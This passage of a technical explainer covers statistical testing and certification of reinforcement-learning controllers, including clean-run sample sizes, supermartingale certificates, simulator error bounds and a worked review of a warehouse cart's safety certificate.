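The unsound methods in the first row reach the promised confidence only on average over all values of p. The corrected Wilson interval has the weakness for rare events described earlier. Meggendorfer and two colleagues had recommended it, but all three also co-wrote the later paper, which recommends Clopper-Pearson instead.

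Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough makes even Clopper-Pearson unsound, as with the repeated checks discussed earlier. Budde and colleagues surveyed existing tools and found that five of the eight that accept a fixed number of runs used a sound method by default. Of the ten that accept a target precision, only two did, and both used Hoeffding's inequality.

The simplest sound procedure is to fix the number of runs in advance at 9,701. This number allows for the worst case, p = 0.5, so a pilot test can reduce it. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pilot runs succeed. Using 0.01 of δ for the pilot, the tester can conclude that p is at least about 0.93. With the remaining 0.04, about 2,900 new runs are enough for ε = 0.01, or about 3,900 including the pilot. The final interval uses only the new runs.

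### When no run fails

For a safety test, the most welcome result is that no run fails. If each run fails with probability p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals δ, which is

1 − δ^(1/n).

For large n this is close to ln(1/δ)/n. With δ = 0.05 that is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the first three of these numbers, and the formula gives the fourth:

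| Failure probability per run | Clean runs needed to show it is lower, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 |

At 99% confidence, the last number rises to the 4.61 million tests given in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval requires about 3.7 million runs at 95%, because it reserves half of δ for an unnecessary lower bound. Hoeffding's inequality is impractical here because it would require 1.5 trillion runs.

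Whether three million runs is a lot depends on how long each one takes. The 2014 study ran 320 software tests per second on one processor core. At that rate, three million runs take less than three hours. A physical robot that needs a minute per run would take almost six years.

Small tests can easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to tests meant to provoke harmful answers from language models. If a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts will produce none with probability 0.73.

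If one run fails, the tester can still support a failure probability below 10⁻⁶, but only if the test was planned in advance. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.74 million runs. A tester who plans for 3 million clean runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4.74 million runs has two chances to pass. If the true failure probability is exactly 10⁻⁶, this tester passes the policy with probability 0.076 instead of 0.05.

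Retraining the policy after a failure creates a new policy, so the count restarts from zero. Even with a new count each time, testing more versions raises the chance that at least one passes. If a developer tests ten versions in turn, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, that chance is 0.40.

### Runs without a step limit

Three million runs of 1,000 steps without a failure provide no evidence about later steps. For example, a counter in the controller might overflow after 5,000 steps and make every longer run fail.

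Unfinished runs are easy to handle for some tasks. Suppose a delivery robot's mission ends at the goal, so nothing can go wrong afterwards. When the tester cuts off the runs, each one has reached the goal, has failed or is still going. Counting the unfinished runs as failures gives a valid upper bound on the probability of ever failing. If 9,990 of 10,000 runs reach the goal and the other ten are unfinished, the failure probability is at most 0.0017 with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't require p_min, because the tester already knows the goal is safe.

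Other tasks have no such end. A robot that must stay out of the pit forever never finishes, so every clean run would count as a failure. To get a useful upper bound, the tester has to show that runs enter a region from which the pit is unreachable. A region that looks safe may have a rare exit that no run has taken, as with the leaky and sealed MDPs. The tester therefore needs p_min or the support, even though the policy is fixed.

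With p_min, the exit test from the section on loops can decide the outcome of each run. A run may pass through several suspected regions before it reaches one it cannot leave, so Daca and colleagues make the test stricter for each new suspected region. The number of runs still does not depend on the number of states, but each run can be much longer, and the exit tests use up part of δ.

The program also has to store the states a run has visited, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. Budde and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every dead end is a single state, as it is in most standard benchmarks. A trained policy that circles among several states would violate this assumption.

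### Certificates for success with probability 1

Some even stricter requirements demand that the policy reach the target with probability 1. No number of successful runs can show this. For example, three million successes only support a probability above 0.999999. In October 2026, Akshay and colleagues asked whether samples could instead provide a mathematical proof, called a certificate.

Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale. This is a score V(s) ≥ 0 for every state such that, for some fixed d > 0, every state s outside the target satisfies

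V(s) ≥ Σ P(t) · V(t) + d,

where P(t) is the probability that the policy's action in s leads to t. In other words, the score falls by at least d per step on average until the run reaches the target.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target. Each step moves it 0.01 units closer with probability 0.75 and 0.01 units further away with probability 0.25, and it stops once it is within 1 unit. The distance can serve as the score because it falls by 0.005 units per step on average.

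The score starts at V(s0), falls by at least d per step on average until the run reaches the target, and never becomes negative, so the expected number of steps to the target is at most V(s0)/d, which is 2,000 for the robot. This expected number would be infinite if the run had a positive probability of never reaching the target, so the run reaches it with probability 1.

In a finite chain that reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, the expected number of remaining steps is a valid score. Each step before the target lowers it by exactly 1 on average, so d = 1. For the leaky MDP, which reaches the goal with probability 0.000001 per step, the score of the waiting state is 1,000,000 and the average score after one step is 999,999. No score with d = 1 can be lower than the expected number of steps, because V(s)/d is an upper bound on that number.

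If the transition probabilities are known, a program can find this score by solving a system of linear equations. Much research on certificates assumes such knowledge. For example, *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) treats the random disturbances as unknown but the system's response to them as known.

Averaging the lengths of simulated runs is not a safe substitute, because the sample can miss a few very long runs that dominate the expected length. Budde and colleagues show that samples alone give a sound lower bound on such an expected value, but an upper bound also needs limits on the number of states and on p_min. Even for five states and p_min = 0.05, their formula has to allow for runs of more than 500 million steps.

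### Why a size-only sample budget is not enough

Without p_min, no sample size that depends only on δ and the numbers of states and actions is enough to check or learn a certificate. For checking, one example is a candidate certificate that gives the waiting state a score of 1 and the goal a score of 0. It is valid in the leaky MDP, with d = 0.000001, but invalid in the sealed MDP, where the score never falls. A checker would have to tell the two MDPs apart, and their samples can look identical for an arbitrarily long time.

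For learning, Akshay and colleagues use a chain of three states, q0, q1 and q2, in which the only way to the target q2 is a rare transition from q1. The scores 2, 1 and 0 are a valid certificate however rare this transition is, so a learner could output them without taking any samples. Akshay and colleagues are therefore not quite right to argue that a learner must see the transition before it can output a correct certificate.

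The conclusion still holds, as two slightly different chains show. Each has two states, a and b, and a target, and runs start in a. In the first chain, a leads to b and b leads to the target. In the second, b leads to a and a leads to the target. Each move has a tiny probability q per step, and otherwise the state stays the same. A valid score must be higher in a than in b for the first chain and lower for the second, so no score is valid for both. The chains produce the same data until a run leaves a, so if q is small enough, the learner will be wrong about one of them with a probability of nearly one half or more.

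### Transferring the score from a learned model

Akshay and colleagues prove that learning becomes possible if p_min is known. Their method estimates the transition probabilities from samples, calculates the expected number of steps to the target in the learned model, and uses that number as the score for the real system.

The score falls by exactly 1 per step in the learned model, but the real probabilities are slightly different. Let η be the model error, meaning the sum of the absolute differences between the true and the learned probabilities over all transitions. Let B be the largest score of any state. Replacing the learned probabilities by the true ones changes the average score after one step by at most Bη. In the real system, the score therefore still falls by at least

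1 − Bη

per step. If η is below 1/B, this is positive and the certificate is valid.

To choose the accuracy before sampling, the tester needs a limit on B. Let D be the largest distance to the target, counted as the smallest number of transitions that can lead there from a given state. From any state, the policy reaches the target within D steps with probability at least p_min^D. On average it therefore succeeds after at most 1/p_min^D attempts of D steps each, so the expected number of steps is at most D/p_min^D. This limit is for the real system. In the learned model, the estimates of these transitions might be as low as p_min/2, so the limit becomes

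B ≤ D / (p_min/2)^D.

For p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, B could be as large as 16 million, and η must be below 6.25 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem requires half of that, about 3 × 10⁻⁸, to leave a margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating even one transition probability to within this error with δ = 0.05 takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ samples, or 60 years at a million samples per second.

The required accuracy depends heavily on the system. In a chain of five steps where each step succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, B is 50, so an error below 0.02 is enough. If every failed step leads back to the start instead, B is about 111,000 and the error must be below 0.000009. Using a different score would not allow a larger error in that chain, because B/d is always at least the expected number of steps.

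A tester usually doesn't know D either, only that it is less than the number of states. Using that bound, the required accuracy for 100 states and p_min = 0.1 is about 10⁻¹³¹. Akshay and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee and don't claim that it is efficient. They leave open whether the exponential dependence on D is necessary.

In practice, checking the condition after sampling makes more sense. The tester calculates B in the learned model, uses confidence bounds to find an upper limit on η, and accepts the certificate if that limit is below 1/B. Akshay and colleagues remark that p_min is needed only to set the accuracy in advance. Without p_min, the tester can still obtain a valid certificate if the list of states is complete, but cannot know beforehand how many samples this will take.

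### Results on seven models

Akshay and colleagues tested the condition η < 1/B on seven models. They calculated the score in one version of each model, changed the probabilities slightly and checked whether the score was still valid. They did not learn any of the models from samples.

| Model | Error η | Largest score B | Guaranteed fall, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
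| Cycle with one bottleneck of 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Model without cycles | 0.010 | 3.132 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Grid world | 0.010 | 5.001 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 0.010 | 15.695 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The condition failed on three of the seven models, all with rare transitions that make B large. The certificate was still valid on all seven, so Akshay and colleagues conclude that the condition is conservative.

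That conclusion depends on which changes they made. In the first model, one state with a score of 150 leads directly to the target with a probability of at least 0.0067. Redirecting 0.0067 to the state with a score of 200 produces an error of 0.0133, less than the 0.0167 in the table. A step from the first state would then raise the score by 0.33 on average instead of lowering it, so the certificate would be invalid. The experiment shows that the score often remains a valid certificate after a change of this size, but a tester who knows only η cannot assume that it will.

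The condition can be relaxed without any new risk, though. The definition of η adds up the errors of all states and actions, including actions the policy never uses. The proof treats each state separately and uses only the error for the action the policy takes there, so it is enough for that error, summed over the next states, to be below 1/B in each state.

### States that the policy rarely or never visits

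A ranking supermartingale exists only if the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, including states that it never visits. If "go" in the four-state example always led to the goal, the policy "detour, go" would reach the goal with probability 1 and never enter the pit. But the score would still have to fall at the pit, which is impossible because the system never leaves it, so no certificate exists. Many models of safety-critical systems include a permanent failure state like the pit. The tester can remove such states from the model, but only after establishing that the policy cannot reach them.

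Learning the model also requires samples from every state. Akshay and colleagues allow the learner only to take a step or reset to the start, and they cite earlier results for the claim that an accurate model can be learned from a polynomial number of samples. One of these sources is a 2013 article by Azar, Munos and Kappen about learning with a generative model, a simulator that can sample any state and action directly. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012), an earlier paper by the same three, proves a bound for such a simulator on the error in discounted values rather than in transition probabilities.

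Runs from a single start state may not supply these samples. Suppose each step in a chain leads to the target with probability 0.9 and to the next state with probability 0.1. Every state is one step from the target, so D = 1 and the theorem requires an accuracy of only 0.025. But a run reaches the 20th state after the start with probability 10⁻²⁰, so the learner will almost certainly never see that state. If it were a trap, the policy would reach the target with probability just below 1, and no certificate would exist. Proving a probability of exactly 1 therefore requires ruling out such traps, even though they are too unlikely to affect a claim of at least 0.999999.

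If the policy visits all the relevant states often enough, far fewer samples can establish that it succeeds with probability 1. In a finite chain, the policy does so if every state it can visit has a path to the target, however unlikely that path is. Seeing a transition once proves it is possible. The tester then only has to rule out unseen transitions to other states, which the exit test does if p_min is known. With p_min = 0.1 and five states outside the target, 66 samples of each state are enough for δ = 0.05, whereas the certificate method needs 2 × 10¹⁵ for a single probability. This also avoids the problem with the pit, because states the policy cannot reach no longer matter.

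The certificate is still useful because it gives an upper bound on the expected time to the target and can be monitored after deployment. The monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues bets at every step that the score will fall by less than the certificate requires, and it raises an alarm when its winnings reach 1/δ times the initial stake. If the certificate is correct, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ. If the robot in their example began to slip half the time instead of a quarter of the time, a monitor that always placed the largest allowed bet would typically raise an alarm within a few dozen steps. The robot may still reach its target after an alarm. With a slip probability of 0.4, for instance, it gets closer on average, but more slowly than the certificate requires. The certificate may also be invalid even if no alarm has been raised, since the robot may not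 yet have reached the part of the slope where it slips.

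## Judging a guarantee for a safety-critical system

A certificate for a reinforcement-learning controller usually describes its behaviour in a simulator, but a reviewer has to judge the real machine. Even if the vendor used a valid interval, fixed the number of runs in advance and chose a small δ (which limits how often the procedure errs), the bound may not hold outside the simulator.

### What a small simulator error costs

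The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If "go" leads to the pit with probability 0.05 in the simulator and 0.07 in reality, the distance is 0.02.

Suppose that, in every state, the simulator's distribution over next states is within e of the real one. Imagine running both systems side by side from the same state, with their random draws linked so that they take the same step as often as possible. They then agree on each step with probability at least 1 − e. While they agree, the controller sees the same state in both and reacts in the same way, so they stay together for H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. A failure within H steps can happen in only one of the systems if they have separated by then. The two failure probabilities therefore differ by at most

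1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ H · e.

For e = 10⁻⁴ and H = 1,000, H · e is 0.1 and the slightly tighter expression on the left is 0.095. If the simulator's failure probability is at most 0.001, the real system's could still be as high as 0.096.

Lobel and Parr (2024) used the same compounding of agreement in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* to improve an older bound on errors in discounted rewards, and proved that their bound is the best possible. In their example, one model never leaves a state, while the other leaves it with a small probability at every step.

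That example also shows why no bound follows automatically for an unlimited number of steps. As H grows, (1 − e)^H shrinks to zero and the bound rises to 1. If the target in the leaky and sealed MDPs is a failure state, the failure probability is 0 in a sealed simulator and 1 in a leaky machine, even though e is only one in a million.

A bound is possible if missions end in a state from which nothing more can go wrong, both in reality and in the simulator. The real and simulated runs then have to match only until the mission ends, so the difference is at most e times the average number of steps. With e = 10⁻⁴ and an average of 50 steps, that is 0.005. For machines that keep running, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves. If each step meets the certificate's condition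 with probability at least 1 − ε, the system safely reaches the region within K steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^K and is safe from then on. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and K = 50, this bound is 0.995. However, the guarantee requires establishing that the real system never leaves the region, which simulation cannot do.

A simulator's errors matter only in situations the controller reaches. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the difference between a controller's value in the simulator and in the real system as a sum of one-step errors along the real system's runs. A poor model of ice therefore does no harm if the controller never drives on ice, but the next version of the controller might drive on it.

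The reviewer should ask where e comes from. For one action in one state, it takes about 30,000 trials on the real system to rule out, at 95% confidence, a single outcome of probability 10⁻⁴ that the simulator omits. A vendor who gives e = 10⁻⁴ for every state has therefore probably assumed that value rather than measured it.

### Comparing the simulator with something better

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) measured the gap between a simple mathematical model of a wheeled robot and a detailed simulator. The controller they designed by treating the simulator as deterministic collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while a new controller that allowed for randomness had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

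Sangeerth and colleagues give a 95.95% guarantee for the second controller, but it covers only the average trajectory. If half of all runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right wall, the average trajectory can still go safely down the middle. The proof also has a gap, because it bounds the error for one state and input at a time, then treats all the bounds as correct together. The robot has 441 possible inputs, so even for a single state, error probabilities of 0.0028 add up to more than 1. The 1,000 runs without a collision are better evidence. They support, at 95% confidence, a collision probability below 0.003 from the starting point used in those runs. Both the guarantee and the test runs apply to the detailed simulator, which the paper assumes is close to reality.

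Real trials avoid that assumption. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones to get a valid interval for real performance. The simplest way is to run the same situations in the simulator and on the robot. Suppose the simulated success rate is close to 0.5, and the outcomes differ in 6 of 300 paired trials. With 95% confidence, they differ at most 4% of the time, so the real success probability is within about 0.04 of the simulated one. The 300 real trials alone would give a margin of about 0.06.

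Pairing in this way doesn't help with rare failures. If all 300 pairs agree and no run fails, the disagreement rate is at most 0.01, but 300 real runs without a failure support a failure probability below 0.01 even without a simulator.

### Neural-network controllers

Most tools for verifying neural networks check one decision at a time, for example whether sensor noise could make the network drive forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list only three methods that cover more than one step. They warn that a controller can pass such a check at every step and still cause an accident, because small errors add up and its actions determine which states it reaches next.

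Counting failures over whole runs covers these effects up to a step limit. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained neural controllers for a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor drone. They alternated between training and statistical checks, and enlarged the region of starting states whenever a controller passed. The final controllers had no failures in simulation, which supports a failure probability of at most 1% with 99% confidence, a bound that requires 459 runs without a failure. Controllers from four standard training methods failed in 2.6% to 13.7% of cart runs and 5.3% to 47.6% of drone runs started from the original region, although their training had converged to similar rewards.

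On real hardware, the better of the two neural cart controllers started 10 cm off target and settled in 58 steps, just over a second. A classical controller with a mathematical safety proof took 953 steps. On the drone, the classical controller failed when a large fan blew at the drone. Its proof assumed a simplified linear model, which did not describe the drone in the wind.

But the same study shows that we can learn little from ε and δ alone about whether a controller is ready. Controllers from the first training stage had also passed the check with the same 1% failure bound and 99% confidence, but over a smaller region. One of them could not stabilise the real cart, and neither of the two drone controllers completed its course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues therefore suggest using the size of the verified region as a sign of whether a controller is ready. There were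 also few hardware tests, and supporting the 1% figure on the real drone would take another 459 flights without a failure.

The reviewer also needs to know which distribution the failure rate is averaged over. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that checks based on sampled runs bound the rate over a distribution, not the worst case. A controller with a 1% failure rate could still fail every time it starts in one corner that contains 1% of the starting states. If the machine normally starts in that corner, the controller will fail in normal use.

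Some methods separate the two kinds of risk. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) bounds the share of bad states and, separately, the risk in all the others. For instance, an average risk of 0.0001 means that at most 1% of states can have a risk above 1%. This guarantee covers only a single step, after which the system may be in one of the bad states. To combine steps, the guarantee must hold for all relevant states at once. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* distinguishes such "uniform" guarantees from "pointwise" ones.

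### Hidden and continuous states

Suppose a vehicle crosses two bridges, and 10% of days are icy. On an icy day, it skids on each bridge with probability 0.5, and on other days it never skids. The recorded state does not include ice. The skid probability estimated from transition counts is then 0.05 per bridge, and in a Markov model, the probability of skidding on both is 0.05² = 0.0025. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, ten times as high.

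This can show up in the logs, because a second skid follows the first 50% of the time, not 5%. The reviewer should ask whether the vendor compared how often each transition occurred after different histories. As with the robot with the jammed motor, the vendor can add the missing variable to the state or count whole runs, but counting whole runs helps only if the simulator produces icy days.

Continuous states cause a similar problem if the vendor groups them into cells. Suppose the probability of skidding in a bend rises by 0.2 for every extra metre per second, and the model uses speed cells 0.1 m/s wide. The probability can then vary by 0.02 within one cell, which can change the result over ten bends by up to 0.18. Kueffner and colleagues note that one can allow for this error by widening the range of possible transition probabilities, but this requires a limit on how fast they change within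 a cell, which is another assumption if the vendor estimated it from data.

Smaller cells reduce the error, but the number of cells grows quickly as they shrink. The drone's state consists of 12 numbers, so dividing the range of each into ten would give a trillion cells. Whole-run checks don't require dividing the state into cells.

Time can leave gaps as well. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, observe a system at random moments and fit a model with m adjustable numbers. For an error level ε and a confidence of 1 − β, they need

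(2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + m)

observations, or 2,922 for ε = β = 0.01 and m = 10. However, an error level of 1% over a ten-second run leaves a tenth of a second uncovered, which is long enough for a collision. They also assume noise-free sensors, which they concede may be too ideal.

### Changing environments

If worn tyres raise the probability of falling into the pit after "go" from 0.05 to 0.10, a certificate based on the old value is wrong. A vendor can plan for this by certifying the controller for every value up to 0.10 and monitoring the machine in use. The betting method from the section on repeated checks, betting on 0.10 against 0.05, would typically detect the change after about 150 uses of "go".

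Other people may also change their behavior in response to the controller. Suppose pedestrians step in front of a delivery robot in 1% of encounters. Once they learn that it always stops, they may do so in 10%, which would make any risk from sudden stops ten times as large. Data recorded before the robot arrived would not capture this change. The cautious remedy is to let the pedestrians choose their actions in the model and compute the worst case, but the result may be too pessimistic to be useful.

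A less pessimistic approach certifies one controller across many environments. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, treat each day's conditions, such as the wind, as a draw from an unknown distribution. They trained controllers on one set of environments and tested them on 300 others. For a drone, they found with 99% confidence that at most 2.7% of environments reduce the probability of success below 0.71. The drone therefore succeeds on a randomly chosen day with probability at least 0.973 × 0.71 ≈ 0.69. In their experiments, the probability of success fell below the guaranteed level in only 0.2% to 0.5% of environments.

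The number of environments limits this kind of guarantee, however many runs each one gets. With 300 environments, the 2.7% could not fall below 1.5% even if each environment were known perfectly. The guarantee also requires that environments be drawn independently from a distribution that stays the same, so 300 summer days would be little evidence about winter. Schnitzer and colleagues also assume a known support and use corrected Wilson intervals, which can miss the true probability of a rare transition too often.

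### Retraining, failure definitions and multiple certificates

A certificate covers one version of a controller. If a new version acts differently only in some states, the two versions behave identically until a run enters one of those states. The failure probability can therefore rise by at most the probability that a run of the old version enters such a state. The vendor can estimate this probability by feeding old logs to the new network and counting the runs in which it would have acted differently. If that happens in 0.2% of runs, the old certificate remains useful. But retraining usually changes almost every output of a neural network slightly, and the new version then needs a new check. Curcio and colleagues start their check from scratch after every round of retraining.

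Testing more versions also gives a bad controller more chances to pass. If the vendor doesn't know the number of attempts in advance, it can split the allowed error δ by giving attempt i a share of 6δ/(π²i²), as with repeated checks. With δ = 0.01, the 20th attempt then needs 1,104 clean runs instead of 459.

A reviewer who relies on many certificates together has a similar problem. For all 200 certificates in a set to be correct with 95% confidence, each needs δ = 0.00025, which takes about 2.8 times as many clean runs as δ = 0.05. The permitted failure probabilities also add up. Ten components that each fail in at most 0.1% of missions can together cause failures in up to 1% of missions.

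More data cannot correct a wrong definition of failure. In the drone simulations of Curcio and colleagues, a run counted as safe if the drone stayed within 4 metres of the origin in each horizontal direction and tilted less than 1.5 radians, or 86 degrees. The real flight cage was only 4 metres wide, so a drone could have hit the side of the cage on a flight that counted as safe in simulation. The people who will operate the machine should write the list of failures before testing begins. If the vendor keeps complete logs, it can rescore the same runs when somebody finds a failure missing from the list.

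### Visiting unsafe states on purpose

The methods for estimating the reachability value need data about dangerous actions. In the four-state example, 10,000 tries each of "direct" and "go" include about 1,500 falls into the pit. Meggendorfer and colleagues state that their setting allows sampling from unsafe states. On a real machine, those falls would be about 1,500 accidents, so this sampling should be done in simulation, where a fall does no harm.

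Safe exploration is the problem of learning on a real machine without causing accidents. One approach is shielding, in which a separate program blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high. A shield that allows no risk of falling would block both "direct" and "go", and the system would circle between s0 and s1 forever. A shield that allows a 5% risk would block only "direct", but to distinguish the two actions it needs the probabilities, or safe limits on them, in advance. Marzari and colleagues note that shielding has so far worked mainly in small systems with discrete states.

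Data collected behind a shield contain nothing about the blocked actions, so they can't be used to estimate how dangerous those actions are. An offline check, on the other hand, does not prevent accidents. If the deployed machine has a shield, the vendor should check the controller and the shield together, since the shield changes the machine's behaviour when it overrides the controller.

### The case for and against assuming p_min

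Guarantees without a step limit usually depend on p_min, an assumed lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. If this bound is set too high, a dangerous system can look safe. Akshay and colleagues still call the assumption mild because it restricts only transitions that can happen.

The best argument for assuming a lower bound on transition probabilities is that the assumption is explicit. Somebody who watches a million successful runs and concludes that failure is impossible also assumes that transitions below some probability don't matter, but doesn't state that probability. When the bound is stated, an engineer can compare it with component failure rates, and the vendor can recompute the result for a smaller value.

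The argument against it is that the assumption may exclude the events that cause most of the harm. Suppose p_min is 10⁻⁴ and a brake fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per step. A fleet that completes 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps every day will have about ten brake failures a day. Reading p_min from the simulator's source code doesn't help if the programmers left out brake failures, because a value that is correct for the simulator will then be too high for the fleet.

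Each argument is right about a different part of the problem. For ordinary behaviour, such as whether a controller is stuck in a loop, a documented p_min is clearly better than an unstated assumption. Rare hazards need separate treatment. For example, the vendor can force a brake failure at a random moment in each simulated run and measure how often a crash follows. If brakes fail in one run in 1,000 and 30% of those failures lead to a crash, brake failures add 0.0003 to the crash probability per run. This method works only for hazards somebody has thought of, so the list of hazards deserves as much scrutiny as the statistics.

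### A worked review

A fictional vendor submits this certificate for a warehouse cart:

> Controller 7 completed 4,603 simulated deliveries of at most 1,000 steps without hitting a person. With 99% confidence, the probability of a collision is at most 0.001 per delivery.

The arithmetic is correct, since 0.999^4,603 is just under 0.01. The reviewer then asks these questions:

| Question | Good answer | Answer that voids the certificate |
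|---|---|---|
| Is this exact controller on the cart? | Yes, with matching software and settings | Retrained since the test, with no new check |
| How did the vendor choose the number of runs? | Fixed in advance, with new random scenarios | Stopped when the result looked good |
| How many versions took the test? | A complete list | Nobody knows |
| What counts as a collision? | A definition written with warehouse staff before the test | Pinning a person behind a trolley doesn't count |
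| Which conditions do the runs cover? | The layouts, loads and shifts in actual use | Day shifts only, for a cart that works at night |
| What happens after 1,000 steps? | The cart has parked, and unfinished runs count as failures | The cart keeps driving |
| How close is the simulator to the real cart? | Measurements with this controller, or enough real deliveries | No comparison |
| Which rare events are missing? | A list with rates and forced tests | No one has made a list |
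| What could change after approval? | Stated limits, with monitoring | The floor surface has already changed |

Suppose none of the answers voids the certificate, but three weaken it. Six earlier controllers failed the same test, so the seven tests together have an error probability of up to 0.07, which lowers the confidence from 99% to 93%. A fresh test of controller 7 alone would restore the 99%, provided the vendor agrees in advance to accept its result. Measurements on the real cart support e = 10⁻⁵, and deliveries take 200 steps on average, so the simulator error adds at most 0.002. The simulator also leaves out failures of the emergency-stop radio. These affect one delivery in 1,000, and forced tests show that at most half of them lead to a collision, which adds at most 0.0005.

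The limit for the real cart is therefore 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.0005 = 0.0035 per delivery. At 10,000 deliveries a month, the certificate allows up to 35 collisions a month, so the reviewer should not approve the cart for work around people. More simulated deliveries could reduce only the 0.001. The simulator error is the largest term, so the vendor should next improve the simulator or collect more data from the real cart.
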